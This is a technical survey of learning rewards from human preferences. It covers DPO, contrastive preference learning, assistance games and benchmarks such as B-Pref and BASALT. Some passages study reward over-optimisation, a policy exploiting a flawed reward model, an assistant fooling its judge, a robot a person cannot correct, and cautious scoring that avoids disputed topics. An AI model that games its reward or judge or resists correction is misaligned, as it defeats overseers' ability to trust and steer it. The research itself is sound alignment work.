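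They tested this on Anthropic's dataset of preferences, in which some raters judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness. The r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined, so the method detected the mixture without any information about it. They then used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25.1% of these prompts. For a second version of their method, which gives a probability to each of several possible values, the figure was 32.1%. Scoring each response by the low end of its range cut this to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. The benefit therefore came from treating disputed responses cautiously, which makes sense for safety but could also make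 a chatbot avoid any subject on which people disagree.

If the dataset records who gave each answer, the learner can estimate a separate reliability for each person. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) gives each teacher a trust coefficient, which replaces β in the Bradley-Terry formula and can be negative. The learner trusts teachers with positive coefficients, largely ignores those with coefficients near zero, and reverses the answers of those with negative coefficients. The learner fits these coefficients together with the reward. On four simulated robot tasks, the method outperformed PEBBLE, which treats all teachers alike, and two methods designed for unreliable answers.

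Reversing the sign of the reward and of every coefficient leaves the predictions unchanged. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, with the coefficients in place of the planner. Hosseini and colleagues resolve it by assuming that reliable teachers outnumber those who systematically give wrong answers. In synthetic tests that met this condition, their method found the right sign about 99% of the time.

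The method also assumes that all teachers should be judged against one shared reward. In the college example, students who need grants would consistently disagree with the majority about grant information. If the comparisons were mostly about grants, the learner could give those students negative coefficients and count their answers as further evidence for leaving the information out. PrefMoE, a 2026 method from Hosseini and colleagues, instead learns several reward models and varies their weights from one trajectory to another. This allows for different standards of judgement, but someone still has to decide which standard the agent should follow when they conflict.

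## Should the learner build a reward model, train the policy directly, or act while still unsure?

Suppose a teacher says they prefer the path around the rug to the path over it. The learner could raise its estimate of the reward for going around, and later train a policy on that estimate. It could also make its policy more likely to go around without estimating the reward. Or it could treat the answer as evidence of what the teacher wants, then decide whether to act or ask another question first. All three designs can use the same answers and assumptions about the teacher, but errors and gaps in the learner's knowledge affect them differently.

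### Fitting a reward model and optimising it

Kaufmann and colleagues see several benefits in training the reward model separately from the policy, as Christiano and colleagues did. Fitting the reward model is ordinary supervised learning, researchers can test it without the policy, and the agent can train on behaviour that nobody has judged.

The drawback is that policy training searches for the behaviour the reward model scores highest, and a high score can reflect either real quality or an error in the behaviour's favour. Suppose 1,000 responses are equally good and the model's errors on them are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On average, the top-scoring response will be overrated by about 3.2 points, compared with about 1.5 if there are ten responses. A more thorough search therefore finds larger errors in the same reward model, a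 problem called *over-optimisation*.

In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) show how poor a learned reward can be. They fitted a Bradley-Terry reward model for two tasks in which a simulated walker has to run or flip. The learned rewards clustered in the middle of the range, and the resulting policies had much lower returns than policies based on the ground-truth reward. They call this over-optimisation, although the comparison doesn't show how the true return changes as optimisation continues.

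Some errors arise because the reward model learns from whole segments, but the policy then relies on its scores for single steps. A three-step segment with a return of 3 could have rewards of 1, 1 and 1, or of 5, −1 and −1, and comparing returns can't distinguish the two. *PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) avoids single-step scores during policy training. It estimates the advantage of a whole segment, then trains the policy to imitate the recorded actions, giving more weight to actions from better segments. It outperformed established methods on simulated walking and robot-arm tasks. However, it gives every action in a segment the same weight, so the policy learns to imitate a mistake in a good segment as strongly as the actions that made the segment good.

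### Limiting over-optimisation

Work on language models usually adds a penalty for moving away from a *reference policy*, typically the model as it was before this stage of training. The policy π then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \lambda\, D_{KL}\left(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

where x is the prompt, y is the response and λ is the strength of the penalty. The second term is the average of ln(π/π_ref) over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two policies are the same, and large when the new policy favours responses that the reference policy rarely gives. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain that the penalty keeps the policy close to the responses on which the reward model is accurate. It also stops the policy from giving the same high-scoring response every time.

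For example, suppose a prompt has three possible responses. A good one is worth 2, a plain one is worth 1, and a nonsense one is worth −5. The reference policy gives them with probabilities of 0.5, 0.499 and 0.001. The reward model scores the first two correctly but gives the nonsense a 5. The table shows the best policy for each penalty.

| Penalty strength λ | Probability of nonsense | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
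|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.001 | 1.50 | 1.49 |
| 2 | 0.006 | 1.64 | 1.59 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 1.82 | 1.54 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 3.18 | −0.98 |
| 0 | 1 | 5 | −5 |

As the penalty weakens, the learned reward keeps rising, while the true reward improves slightly and then collapses. A developer who watched only the learned reward would miss the collapse. The penalty helps here because the reference policy almost never produces the nonsense. It would help much less if the reward model overrated a response that the reference policy already gave often.

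Fresh feedback corrects the reward model itself. Only about one in 500 random pairs from the reference policy would contain the nonsense, so a fixed dataset might never reveal the error. After training with λ = 0.5, almost half of random pairs would compare the nonsense with another response, and the teacher's answers would soon lower the nonsense's score. This works only if the teacher can recognise the fault, and the user with the silent installation log could not.

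### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. For one prompt, the penalised objective is equal to

$$\lambda \ln Z(x) - \lambda\, D_{KL}\left(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi^*\right), \qquad \pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\lambda}$$

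where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities in π* add up to 1. Only the second term depends on the policy, and it costs nothing when π = π*, so π* is the best policy. The probabilities in the table come from this formula.

With a real language model, Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which is far too expensive to compute. But solving the formula for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \lambda \ln \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \lambda \ln Z(x)$$

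The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. Replacing π* with the policy in training, π_θ, gives the DPO loss for a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l:

$$-\ln \sigma\left(\hat r(x, y_w) - \hat r(x, y_l)\right)$$

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) and r̂ = λ ln(π_θ/π_ref) is the *implied reward* of a response. This is the usual cross-entropy loss, with the implied reward in place of a reward model's score.

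The example with three responses confirms this. With λ = 1, the best policy gives the good response with probability 0.711, up from 0.5, and the plain one with probability 0.261, down from 0.499. The logarithms of the ratios of new to old probability are 0.35 and −0.65, which differ by 1, as do the two rewards.

Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, this form doesn't restrict which preferences the learner can represent. For any reward function, there is a policy whose implied reward differs from it by an amount that depends only on the prompt, and this difference changes neither the preferences nor the best policy.

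Each training step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The step is larger when the rejected response has the higher implied reward. The weight on the update is 0.88 if the rejected response's implied reward is 2 higher than the preferred one's, and 0.12 if it is 2 lower. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the language model could degenerate.

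DPO doesn't need to generate new responses during training, and in the original experiments, on models with up to 6 billion parameters, it did at least as well as reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the loss still applies the penalty through the reference model. If raters are wrong about a kind of response, the policy still learns their mistake directly, and there is no separate reward model to inspect first.

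### Contrastive preference learning

DPO treats a whole response as one action, but a robot takes many actions in a row. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) extends direct training to such sequences by assuming, as Knox and colleagues proposed, that people choose by regret. Regret had been difficult to use because it depends on the optimal advantage A*, which the learner can't compute without knowing the reward.

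Hejna and colleagues use a result from *maximum-entropy* reinforcement learning, in which the agent also gets a bonus, with weight α, for keeping its actions varied. In that setting,

$$A^*(s,a) = \alpha \ln \pi^*(a \mid s)$$

An action that the best policy almost always takes has an advantage near zero, and an action it rarely takes has a strongly negative one. Putting this into the regret model gives a loss that contains only the policy:

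$$-\ln \sigma\left(\alpha \sum_{\sigma^+} \gamma^t \ln \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) - \alpha \sum_{\sigma^-} \gamma^t \ln \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right)$$

The sums run over the preferred segment σ⁺ and the rejected segment σ⁻. Suppose a policy steps towards the goal with probability 0.9 and away from it with probability 0.1. With α = γ = 1, the predicted probability that the teacher prefers two steps towards the goal to two steps away is 0.81/(0.81 + 0.01), or about 0.99. Partial return gave 0.5 for the same choice when every step had a reward of −1. Hejna and colleagues show that DPO is the special case of their method where each segment is a single step and both segments start from the same state.

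With unlimited answers from a teacher who follows the regret model, the method finds the optimal policy, but with a limited dataset it may not. Suppose the policy gives a preferred action a probability of 0.4 and a rejected one 0.2. With α = 1, the loss is 0.41. The loss is the same if the probabilities are 0.04 and 0.02, even though that policy gives the remaining 94% of its probability to actions that nobody compared.

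To discourage this, Hejna and colleagues give less weight to the rejected segment's sum. With a weight of one half, the losses become 0.75 and 1.51, so the policy that stays closer to the data has the lower loss. This adjustment partly substitutes for the reference policy in DPO.

Contrastive preference learning was tested on six simulated robot-arm tasks, with data from policies that succeeded about half the time. The main alternative first learned a reward model, then used offline reinforcement learning. When the policies saw the robot's state as numbers and each segment appeared in only one comparison, contrastive preference learning did better on five of the six tasks. With camera images and equally few comparisons, the two methods performed about the same on most tasks. Contrastive preference learning trained in 10.2 hours and used 2.1 million parameters, while the alternative took 16.5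 hours and used 9.6 million.

The simulated teacher in these tests based its answers on regret, as the method assumes. Results with 100 or 500 answers from people were less consistent. The method scored 109.1 against 88.6 for the reward-model approach on one hopping-robot dataset, but 48.3 against 71.6 on one walking-robot dataset. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the person who labelled the walking data followed fixed rules that didn't match the regret model.

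Researchers continue to build on the method, for example in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025). Taranovic and colleagues argue, however, that direct methods struggle when preference data is scarce, because they have no reward model to capture how different states and actions are related. Yang and colleagues use an approach between the two designs. Their agent first learns, without any rewards, how to behave under many possible reward functions. The comparisons then only have to identify a vector of a few hundred numbers that selects the agent's behaviour. The agent outperformed standard methods with far fewer comparisons, but first needs a large amount of unlabelled experience.

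### Acting while still unsure

In an *assistance game*, the agent doesn't have to settle on one reward function before it acts. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a person and a robot who act in the same environment and share one reward. That reward depends on a quantity θ, which stands for what the person wants. The person knows θ, while the robot starts with only a probability for each possible value. Together they try to maximise

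$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t^H, a_t^R; \theta)\right]$$

where a^H is the person's action and a^R is the robot's. The robot's aim is always to increase the person's reward, which is different from adopting the person's desires. If it learns that someone wants coffee in the morning, it should bring them coffee, not start wanting coffee itself.

Suppose a robot has two possible goals. It gains 10 points for pursuing the right one, loses 10 for pursuing the wrong one, and loses 1 point if it asks a question first. If it assigns probability p to the likelier goal, acting now is worth 10p − 10(1 − p), or 20p − 10. If the answer is always right, asking first is worth 10 − 1 = 9. The last column shows the value of asking when the answer is right only 90% of the time.

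| Confidence in the likelier goal | Act now | Ask, answer always right | Ask, answer right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 9 | 7 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| 97% | 9.4 | 9 | 8.4 |

The robot should ask until it is 95% confident if the answers are reliable, but only until it is 85% confident if they are less reliable. It might also do better to wait. If the person's next move would reveal the goal and the delay reduces the reward by only 0.5, waiting is worth 9.5. Asking and waiting both follow from the shared reward, so nobody has to program the robot to do either.

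At 60% confidence, a learner that averaged its candidate rewards would score the two goals at 2 and −2 and go straight to the first. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that acting on the average is optimal once the robot can learn nothing more. An assistance game's advantage therefore comes from information the robot can still get.

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah, Freire and colleagues, 2020) argues that reward learning separates finding out what the person wants from acting on it, whereas an assistance game lets one policy do both. In one of its examples, a robot doesn't know which filling someone wants in a pie. It can make the crust first, because every pie needs one, and ask about the filling later. It can also ask only the questions that matter for what it is about to do, and learn from what the person does around the kitchen.

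A person who knows that a robot is learning from them may also deliberately give a demonstration that isn't optimal, though many methods for learning from demonstrations assume that it is. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two office supplies, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. The person values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. Working alone, they would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that treated this as an expert demonstration would make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, they lose 0.02, but the robot learns to make 50 of each, worth 50.

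### AssistanceZero

Earlier experiments with assistance games had about ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) used a task with more than 10^400 possible goals. A person builds a house in the video game Minecraft while an assistant, which can't see the plan, tries to help. The building area is 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, with ten block types and over 20,000 possible actions. The pair gains 1 point for each correct placement or removal of a block and loses 1 point for each incorrect one.

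The researchers first used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train the assistant with a simulated person. The assistant built nothing useful. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, so it learned to do very little. Even after the researchers adjusted the reward and added a separate incentive for placing correct blocks, it built only 7% of the house.

AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing what to do. Its neural network has four outputs: a probability for each possible action, an estimate of future reward, a guess at which block belongs in each location, and a prediction of the person's next action. During training, the assistant uses them as follows:

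1. It simulates many possible sequences of actions, using the network to predict how the person would respond.
2. It estimates the reward of each sequence by averaging over its guesses about the house.
3. It favours actions that led to higher estimated rewards in the simulations.
4. After the episode, training adjusts the network to match what the search chose, what the person did, the reward that followed, and the true plan.

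With the same simulated person, this assistant built 27% of the house and cut the person's block placements and removals from 200 to 158. It did just as well when the researchers switched off the search after training, so extra computation during play doesn't explain the gain.

Laidlaw and colleagues then compared it with two assistants based on how companies train language models. One had learned to predict what people would build next, much as a code-completion tool does. The researchers trained the other further to imitate a human expert helping someone build. A more realistic simulated person gave these results:

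| Assistant | Person's building actions | Built by the assistant | House completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – | 90.0% |
| Predicts people's actions | 240 | 2.3% | 89.8% |
| Imitates a human expert | 241 | 2.9% | 90.4% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% | 92.6% |

In a user study, sixteen people each built the same house five times, once for practice and then, in random order, alone, with the imitation assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert. They rated the imitation assistant's helpfulness at 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the human expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed that when someone corrected a mistake by removing one or two wrong blocks, AssistanceZero would remove others like them.

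The study didn't include an assistant trained on human comparisons, so it doesn't show that assistance games are better than learning a reward model. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that most of the assistant's actions are movements, and a person would struggle to judge whether moving left was better than moving up. Comparing longer clips, as Christiano and colleagues did, might have avoided that problem, although the clips would also have shown the person's own building. AssistanceZero also had the advantage of training on known house plans with an exact reward. The task tests whether an assistant can infer which house someone wants, but not whether it can learn what makes a house good.

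### Computation and the need for a human model

The main technical objection to assistance games is that they are very hard to solve, because the robot has to plan its actions while accounting for what it might learn from each one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that the problem reduces to a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), in which one decision-maker plans without seeing part of the state. The robot then needs to track only the current state and its probabilities for θ, not the whole history. This makes the problem exponentially easier than a general game of this kind, but exact solutions still require too much computation for most realistic tasks.

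AssistanceZero shows that an approximate solution can be useful even with a huge number of goals. Other researchers seek stronger guarantees in special cases. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues) gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for games in which the person and the assistant interact repeatedly. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) identifies a class of games that a robot can solve exactly because the person's first informative action reveals the goal.

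The other objection is that the robot needs a model of how people act. Reward learning needs one too, but in an assistance game the robot must also predict how the person will respond to it. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models, using recordings of five people building houses. Models that chose near-optimal actions, including one that approximated Boltzmann choice, predicted people's actions poorly and built much faster than people. Models that imitated the recordings predicted actions well but built too slowly, finishing about 41% of a house in ten minutes when people finished 80%. The best compromise combined imitation with planning and finished 75%. Assistants trained with this kind of model also worked best with the other simulated people. House building has a clear goal and a small set of actions, so an equally good model of someone using a general-purpose assistant would be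 harder to make.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show how a robot with a plausible model of a person can leave that person unable to correct it. The two are building one of two shapes from blocks. At one point, a person who wants shape A must place the next block at the side, while a person who wants shape B could equally well place it at the side or on top. Suppose the robot starts with a 25% probability for A. If it assumes the person is simply building efficiently, a block at the side raises this to only 40%, because half of the people who want B would also put it there. The robot then completes B. A block on top would only make it surer of B, so a person who wants A cannot stop it.

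A robot that expects the person to communicate through their actions would instead conclude that a block at the side means A, because someone who wanted B could have made that clear by placing the block on top. Critics have objected that this makes the robot more dependent on whether people actually act this way. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that such a robot responds more readily to what people do, which gives them more control even if the model isn't accurate. But a person who wanted B and put the block at the side could still end up with A, at least until the robot gave them a chance to correct it.

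Laidlaw and colleagues suggest applying assistance games to language models. One model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge at the end of the conversation whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant would have a reason to ask clarifying questions, and would gain nothing by fooling the user, because the judge is given the real task. It could still gain by fooling the judge, just as a policy can exploit any other learned reward. For programming, they propose tests hidden from the user, which would give the assistant a reason to look for bugs the user would never notice.

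## How is a benchmark of these methods built?

Contrastive preference learning had better results with a simulated teacher that shared its assumptions than with people. The setup of a test can influence which method wins, so researchers build benchmarks that test every method under the same conditions.

### The parts

A typical benchmark has seven parts. It uses a ground-truth reward to score the trained agent and, if the teacher is simulated, to generate the teacher's answers. The learner has access to the tasks and the teacher's answers, but not to the ground-truth reward.

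| Part | What the designer chooses | How the choice can affect the result |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | What the agent has to do and what it observes | Joint positions given as numbers spare the learner from interpreting images |
| Ground-truth reward | The hidden rule that scores behaviour | If reward comes only at the end of a task, most pairs of short clips have equal returns |
| Teacher | A person, or a program that answers from the hidden reward | A program that compares returns suits learners that assume people do the same |
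| Feedback budget | How many queries the learner gets | A small budget favours methods that also use other data, such as demonstrations |
| Baselines | Which other methods to run, and how carefully to tune them | A badly tuned baseline makes a new method look good |
| Metric | Which number sums up a run | The best score during training hides a later collapse |
| Repeated runs | How many random starts to use and how to average them | With few runs, a lucky start can decide the ranking |

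### B-Pref's tasks and simulated teacher

Lee and colleagues built B-Pref in 2021 because the field had no commonly used benchmark for learning from preferences. Two of its four tasks, Walker-walk and Quadruped-walk, come from the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated bodies to control. The other two, Button Press and Sweep Into, come from Meta-World, a collection of robot-arm tasks. In all four tasks, the agent receives the robot's state as numbers, and the hidden reward gives a score at every step. Lee and colleagues left out camera images and rare rewards because these add separate problems with perception and exploration.

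The budget was at most 2,000 queries for the walking tasks and 10,000 or 20,000 for the robot arm. At the three to five seconds per comparison that Christiano and colleagues measured, 20,000 comparisons would take a person between 17 and 28 hours for a single run. B-Pref therefore uses a program as the teacher. Given two segments, the program does the following:

1. It adds up the hidden rewards in each segment. If even the better total is below a skip threshold, it gives no answer, and the learner discards the query.
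2. If the totals differ by less than an equality threshold, it calls the segments equally good.
3. Otherwise it draws a preference from the Bradley-Terry formula, with rationality coefficient β. Before applying the formula, it multiplies each reward by γ once for every step between that reward and the end of the clip, so that later steps count for more when γ is below 1.
4. With probability ε, it reverses the preference.

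Lee and colleagues start from a perfect teacher and change one setting at a time, which gives six teachers. The table shows how each would compare a segment with rewards of 3, 0 and 0 to a segment with rewards of 0, 0 and 2.5.

| Teacher | Setting | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | β without limit, γ = 1, ε = 0 | The first segment, always |
| Noisy | β = 1 | The first segment, 62% of the time |
| Mistaken | ε = 0.1 | The first segment, 90% of the time |
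| Skipping | Skip threshold above zero | The first segment, unless both totals are very low for the current agent |
| Indifferent | Equality threshold above zero | The first segment, or "equal" once the agent is good enough |
| Short-sighted | γ = 0.9 | The second segment, always |

The short-sighted teacher represents someone who remembers the end of a clip better than the beginning. It values the first segment at 3 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 2.43 and the second at 2.5.

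The two thresholds rise as the agent improves. Each is set to

$$\delta = 0.1 \times \frac{H}{T} \times \bar R$$

where H is the length of a segment, T is the length of an episode, and R̄ is the current policy's average return per episode. The threshold is therefore a tenth of what the agent typically earns in one segment. The two segments above differ by 0.5, so the indifferent teacher prefers the first while the agent earns less than 5 per segment and calls them equal after that.

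The noisy teacher errs mostly when the two segments have similar rewards, while the mistaken teacher gets one answer in ten wrong even when the right answer is obvious. If every reward in the example were ten times larger, the noisy teacher would choose the first segment 99.3% of the time instead of 62%. Lee and colleagues adjust the thresholds to each task's reward scale but keep β at 1, so their noisy teacher is more reliable on tasks with larger rewards.

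### B-Pref's score

To compare results across tasks, Lee and colleagues divide the agent's return by what reinforcement learning achieves with the hidden reward:

$$\text{normalised return} = \frac{\text{average return after training on feedback}}{\text{average return after training on the ground-truth reward}}$$

An agent with a return of 720 scores 0.8 if training on the true reward reaches a return of 900. If that training went badly and reached only 600, the same agent would score 1.2. The robot arm is scored by the share of attempts that succeed.

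Each result is the *interquartile mean* of ten runs, which is the average score after dropping the lowest and highest quarters. Suppose the ten scores are 0.1, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 1.0. The ordinary mean is 0.73 and the interquartile mean is 0.85. The interquartile mean is less sensitive to an unusual result, but it doesn't show that two of the ten runs failed. Lee and colleagues also publish the mean, the median and confidence intervals.

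They also tuned every algorithm separately for each task, which takes only computing time when a hidden reward can score the results. Someone teaching a robot a new task would need people to judge the result of every setting tried.

### PEBBLE against PrefPPO

B-Pref's main comparison is between two algorithms that learn a reward model from preferences and train a policy on it. PrefPPO is the method of Christiano and colleagues with a newer reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO collects experience with the current policy, updates the policy, and throws the experience away. To keep each update small, it maximises the average of

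$$\min\left(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-c,\, 1+c)\, A\right)$$

where A is the action's advantage, ρ is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and "clip" keeps ρ between 1 − c and 1 + c. With c = 0.4, as in B-Pref, raising a good action's probability from 0.5 to 0.7 improves the objective, but raising it further does not. Because PPO uses only fresh experience, it copes well with a reward model that keeps changing, but it needs a lot of experience.

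PEBBLE uses soft actor-critic (SAC), which stores past experience and learns from it repeatedly, so it needs much less experience. But the stored rewards become outdated whenever the reward model changes. A step that the model scored at 0.2 might score 0.7 after the model is trained on new comparisons. PEBBLE therefore recalculates the reward of every stored step each time it updates the model.

PEBBLE also explores before its first query, so that the early clips differ. During this phase the agent gets an artificial reward for reaching unfamiliar states:

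$$r_{\text{explore}}(s) = \ln \lVert s - s_k \rVert$$

where s_k is the k-th nearest state among those it has already visited. A state at distance 10 from that neighbour earns 2.3, and a state at distance 1 earns nothing.

Lee and colleagues gave both algorithms this exploration phase and chose queries for both by ensemble disagreement. PEBBLE did better on most tasks, with large gains on the robot arm. Both learned their reward models in the same way, so the difference mostly reflects how efficiently SAC and PPO use experience and is weak evidence about how best to learn from a teacher.

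Both algorithms did fairly well with the oracle, skipping and indifferent teachers, but often performed poorly with the noisy and mistaken ones. Lee and colleagues tried allowing for careless answers, as Christiano and colleagues had done, but this made little difference in a test of PEBBLE with 500 queries and the mistaken teacher.

On Quadruped-walk, the agents learned more from the teachers that could skip a query or call it a tie than from the oracle. A likely reason is that the oracle always chooses one of the two options, so the learner treats a reward difference of 0.01 as just as clear a preference as a difference of 10.

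### BASALT: Minecraft tasks with human judges

The MineRL BASALT competitions of 2021 and 2022 had no hidden reward at all. In the proposal, *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021), the organisers chose four tasks in the video game Minecraft for which they expected a reward function to be hard to write:

- Find a cave within three minutes, without digging down to make one.
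- Build a beautiful waterfall, then move to a good spot for a picture of it, within five minutes.
- Build a pen next to a village house and get at least two animals of the same kind into it, within five minutes and without harming the village.
- Build a house in the style of the village and give a short tour of it, within twelve minutes.

Entrants received these descriptions, recordings of people doing the tasks, and a baseline that imitated the recordings. They could use any method. The organisers then retrained the leading entries, allowing up to four days of computing and ten hours of human feedback.

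Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, explain the scoring. A judge watches videos of two agents attempting the same task in the same world and decides which did better. A rating system called TrueSkill turns thousands of these verdicts into a skill estimate x for each agent on each task. The final score is the average over the four tasks of

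$$\frac{x - \mu}{\max(\sigma, 1)}$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the estimates for that task. The lower limit of 1 matters when all the agents are about equally good. If three agents had estimates of 25.0, 25.1 and 25.2, dividing by the true standard deviation would place them at −1.2, 0 and 1.2. With the limit, they score −0.1, 0 and 0.1.

In 2021 the top three teams scored 0.67, 0.61 and 0.55, against −0.21 for the baseline. Shah and colleagues think a second round of judging could plausibly have changed their order. The winning team, KAIROS, combined hand-written routines with a navigation policy learned from the recordings and an image classifier trained on about 82,000 labelled images. The runner-up used only imitation. The third-placed team also trained a reward model, but it lacked time and replaced human comparisons with automatic rules, such as "a clip of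 a person is better than a clip of the agent". The reward model predicted these preferences with over 80% accuracy, but training on it didn't visibly improve results, and the team left it out of its entry. None of the top teams asked people for feedback during training.

In 2022 the organisers also supplied a model that could already move around Minecraft. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) gives the results, some of which appear below.

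| Entrant | Approach | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Better of two expert players | – | 2.43 |
| GoUp, first place | Scripts, object detectors and a learned movement policy | 0.73 |
| UniTeam, second place | Copying actions from the most similar recorded situation | 0.13 |
| Supplied baseline | Imitation | −0.32 |
| KAIROS | Imitation plus a reward model from human comparisons | −0.36 |
| KABasalt | Imitation, then reward modelling from comparisons | −0.38 |
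| Random actions | – | −1.35 |

The two teams in the table that tried to learn from comparisons finished slightly below the baseline. This is weak evidence against their methods, because the teams differed in many other ways. KABasalt, for instance, had to overcome many software problems to get reinforcement learning to work with the supplied model. GoUp's lead came partly from its members' knowledge of Minecraft, which they wrote into scripts for placing pillars, walls and doors. The organisers had foreseen that an entry could win without learning from feedback, and gave separate prizes for research contributions, including to KAIROS and KABasalt.

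BASALT can therefore show which agent people judge best at a task, while B-Pref is better at isolating the effect of a single change in method. Shah and colleagues suspect that the lack of a reward function also put people off entering the BASALT competition, because entrants could not easily tell whether a change had helped. The public leaderboard was a poor guide in 2021, since the final ranking was completely different. Scores from different years are not comparable either, because each score is relative to that year's entrants.

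Human judging is also slow. The 2022 ranking used 3,049 valid answers from 65 online workers, after the organisers rejected another 417. This would have taken about 630 hours if every video had run to its time limit and the workers had watched each pair in full, one video after the other. Many answers were draws, which carry little information (28% of verdicts for caves and 44% for animal pens). After the 2021 round, Shah and colleagues recommended allowing three months for evaluation.

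A single verdict doesn't show why an agent won. *BEDD* (2023), a later dataset based on the BASALT tasks, adds judgements on particular points, such as whether the agent found a cave and whether its house matched the village's style.

### What has changed since 2021

Recent papers on control tasks mostly follow B-Pref's approach rather than BASALT's. Four papers from 2026 are examples. Taranovic and colleagues tested PAWS, which trains policies on whole segments. Yang and colleagues tested FB-PbRL, which learns to behave under many possible rewards before it receives any preferences. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues) is designed to learn from as few queries as possible, and *PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues) reuses preferences from earlier tasks on new ones.

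| Method | Main tasks | Comparisons per task | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS | Ten Meta-World tasks and four moving robots | 50 or 500 | 10 |
| FB-PbRL | 16 DeepMind Control Suite tasks | 2,000 | 5 |
| OPRIDE | Meta-World tasks and mazes | 10 | 5 |
| PrefO2O | Seven robot-arm tasks and Walker-walk | 100 on each earlier task, none on the new one | 5 |

All four of B-Pref's tasks still appear in these papers, and Wang and colleagues build their method on PEBBLE. But the query budgets in these papers are much smaller than B-Pref's 20,000 queries for the robot arm.

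PAWS, FB-PbRL and OPRIDE also differ in learning from fixed recordings. The recordings are therefore part of the benchmark, and their quality can affect results more than the feedback does. An offline algorithm that stays close to competent recorded behaviour may do well even with the wrong reward, an effect known as the *survival instinct*. Yang and colleagues chose their tasks partly to avoid this effect.

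The OPRIDE paper includes a zero-reward baseline, which trains the same offline algorithm with every reward set to zero. On a task where the robot pushes an object, the baseline scored 57.5 and OPRIDE scored 59.1 with ten comparisons, so the comparisons added almost nothing. An established method that chooses queries by disagreement scored 10.6, far below the baseline. On a sweeping task, the comparisons clearly helped, as OPRIDE scored 78.5 and the baseline scored 29.0. Without the baseline, the two OPRIDE scores would look like similar evidence of learning from preferences.

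Teachers have changed less consistently. Yang and colleagues use a scripted teacher that can declare ties, and also test the effect of reversing up to 20% of the answers. The simulated teacher for PAWS prefers the segment whose actions the best available policy would have been more likely to take, which is closer to judging by regret than to adding up rewards. This matches the assumption behind PAWS, so it could favor PAWS over methods that assume people compare returns. Taranovic and colleagues partly address this by collecting 50 comparisons per task from each of ten people on two tasks, where a version of PAWS again came first.

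Their metric also depends on the hidden reward. For each run, they smooth the success rate over eight neighbouring evaluations and report the peak. A user without that reward would not know when to stop training and might end up with a worse policy than the published score suggests.

Simple baselines are still useful in a benchmark. In the PAWS experiments with 50 preferences, imitation succeeded on 46.2% of attempts, averaged over the Meta-World tasks, compared with 42.9% for contrastive preference learning. With 500 preferences, contrastive preference learning did better, at 67.6% compared with 57.3% for imitation. A benchmark that tested only one of these preference counts would have given a misleading comparison of the two methods.

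Researchers now use less feedback, and some add answers from real people, but most scores still come from a hidden reward on familiar simulated tasks. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) go further by running their experiments with real users on car-racing games. They use the games' reward only to evaluate the agent, and measure both the agent's performance and the burden on the user.

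### Equal queries, unequal effort

Benchmarks usually give each method the same number of queries, but one query can take a person much longer than another. Suppose clips play at ten steps per second, one after the other, and the person needs two seconds to decide, plus five more if they have to give a reason. The time for 100 queries would be:

| Query | Time for 100 |
|---|---|
| Two clips of 25 steps | 12 minutes |
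| Two clips of 64 steps | 25 minutes |
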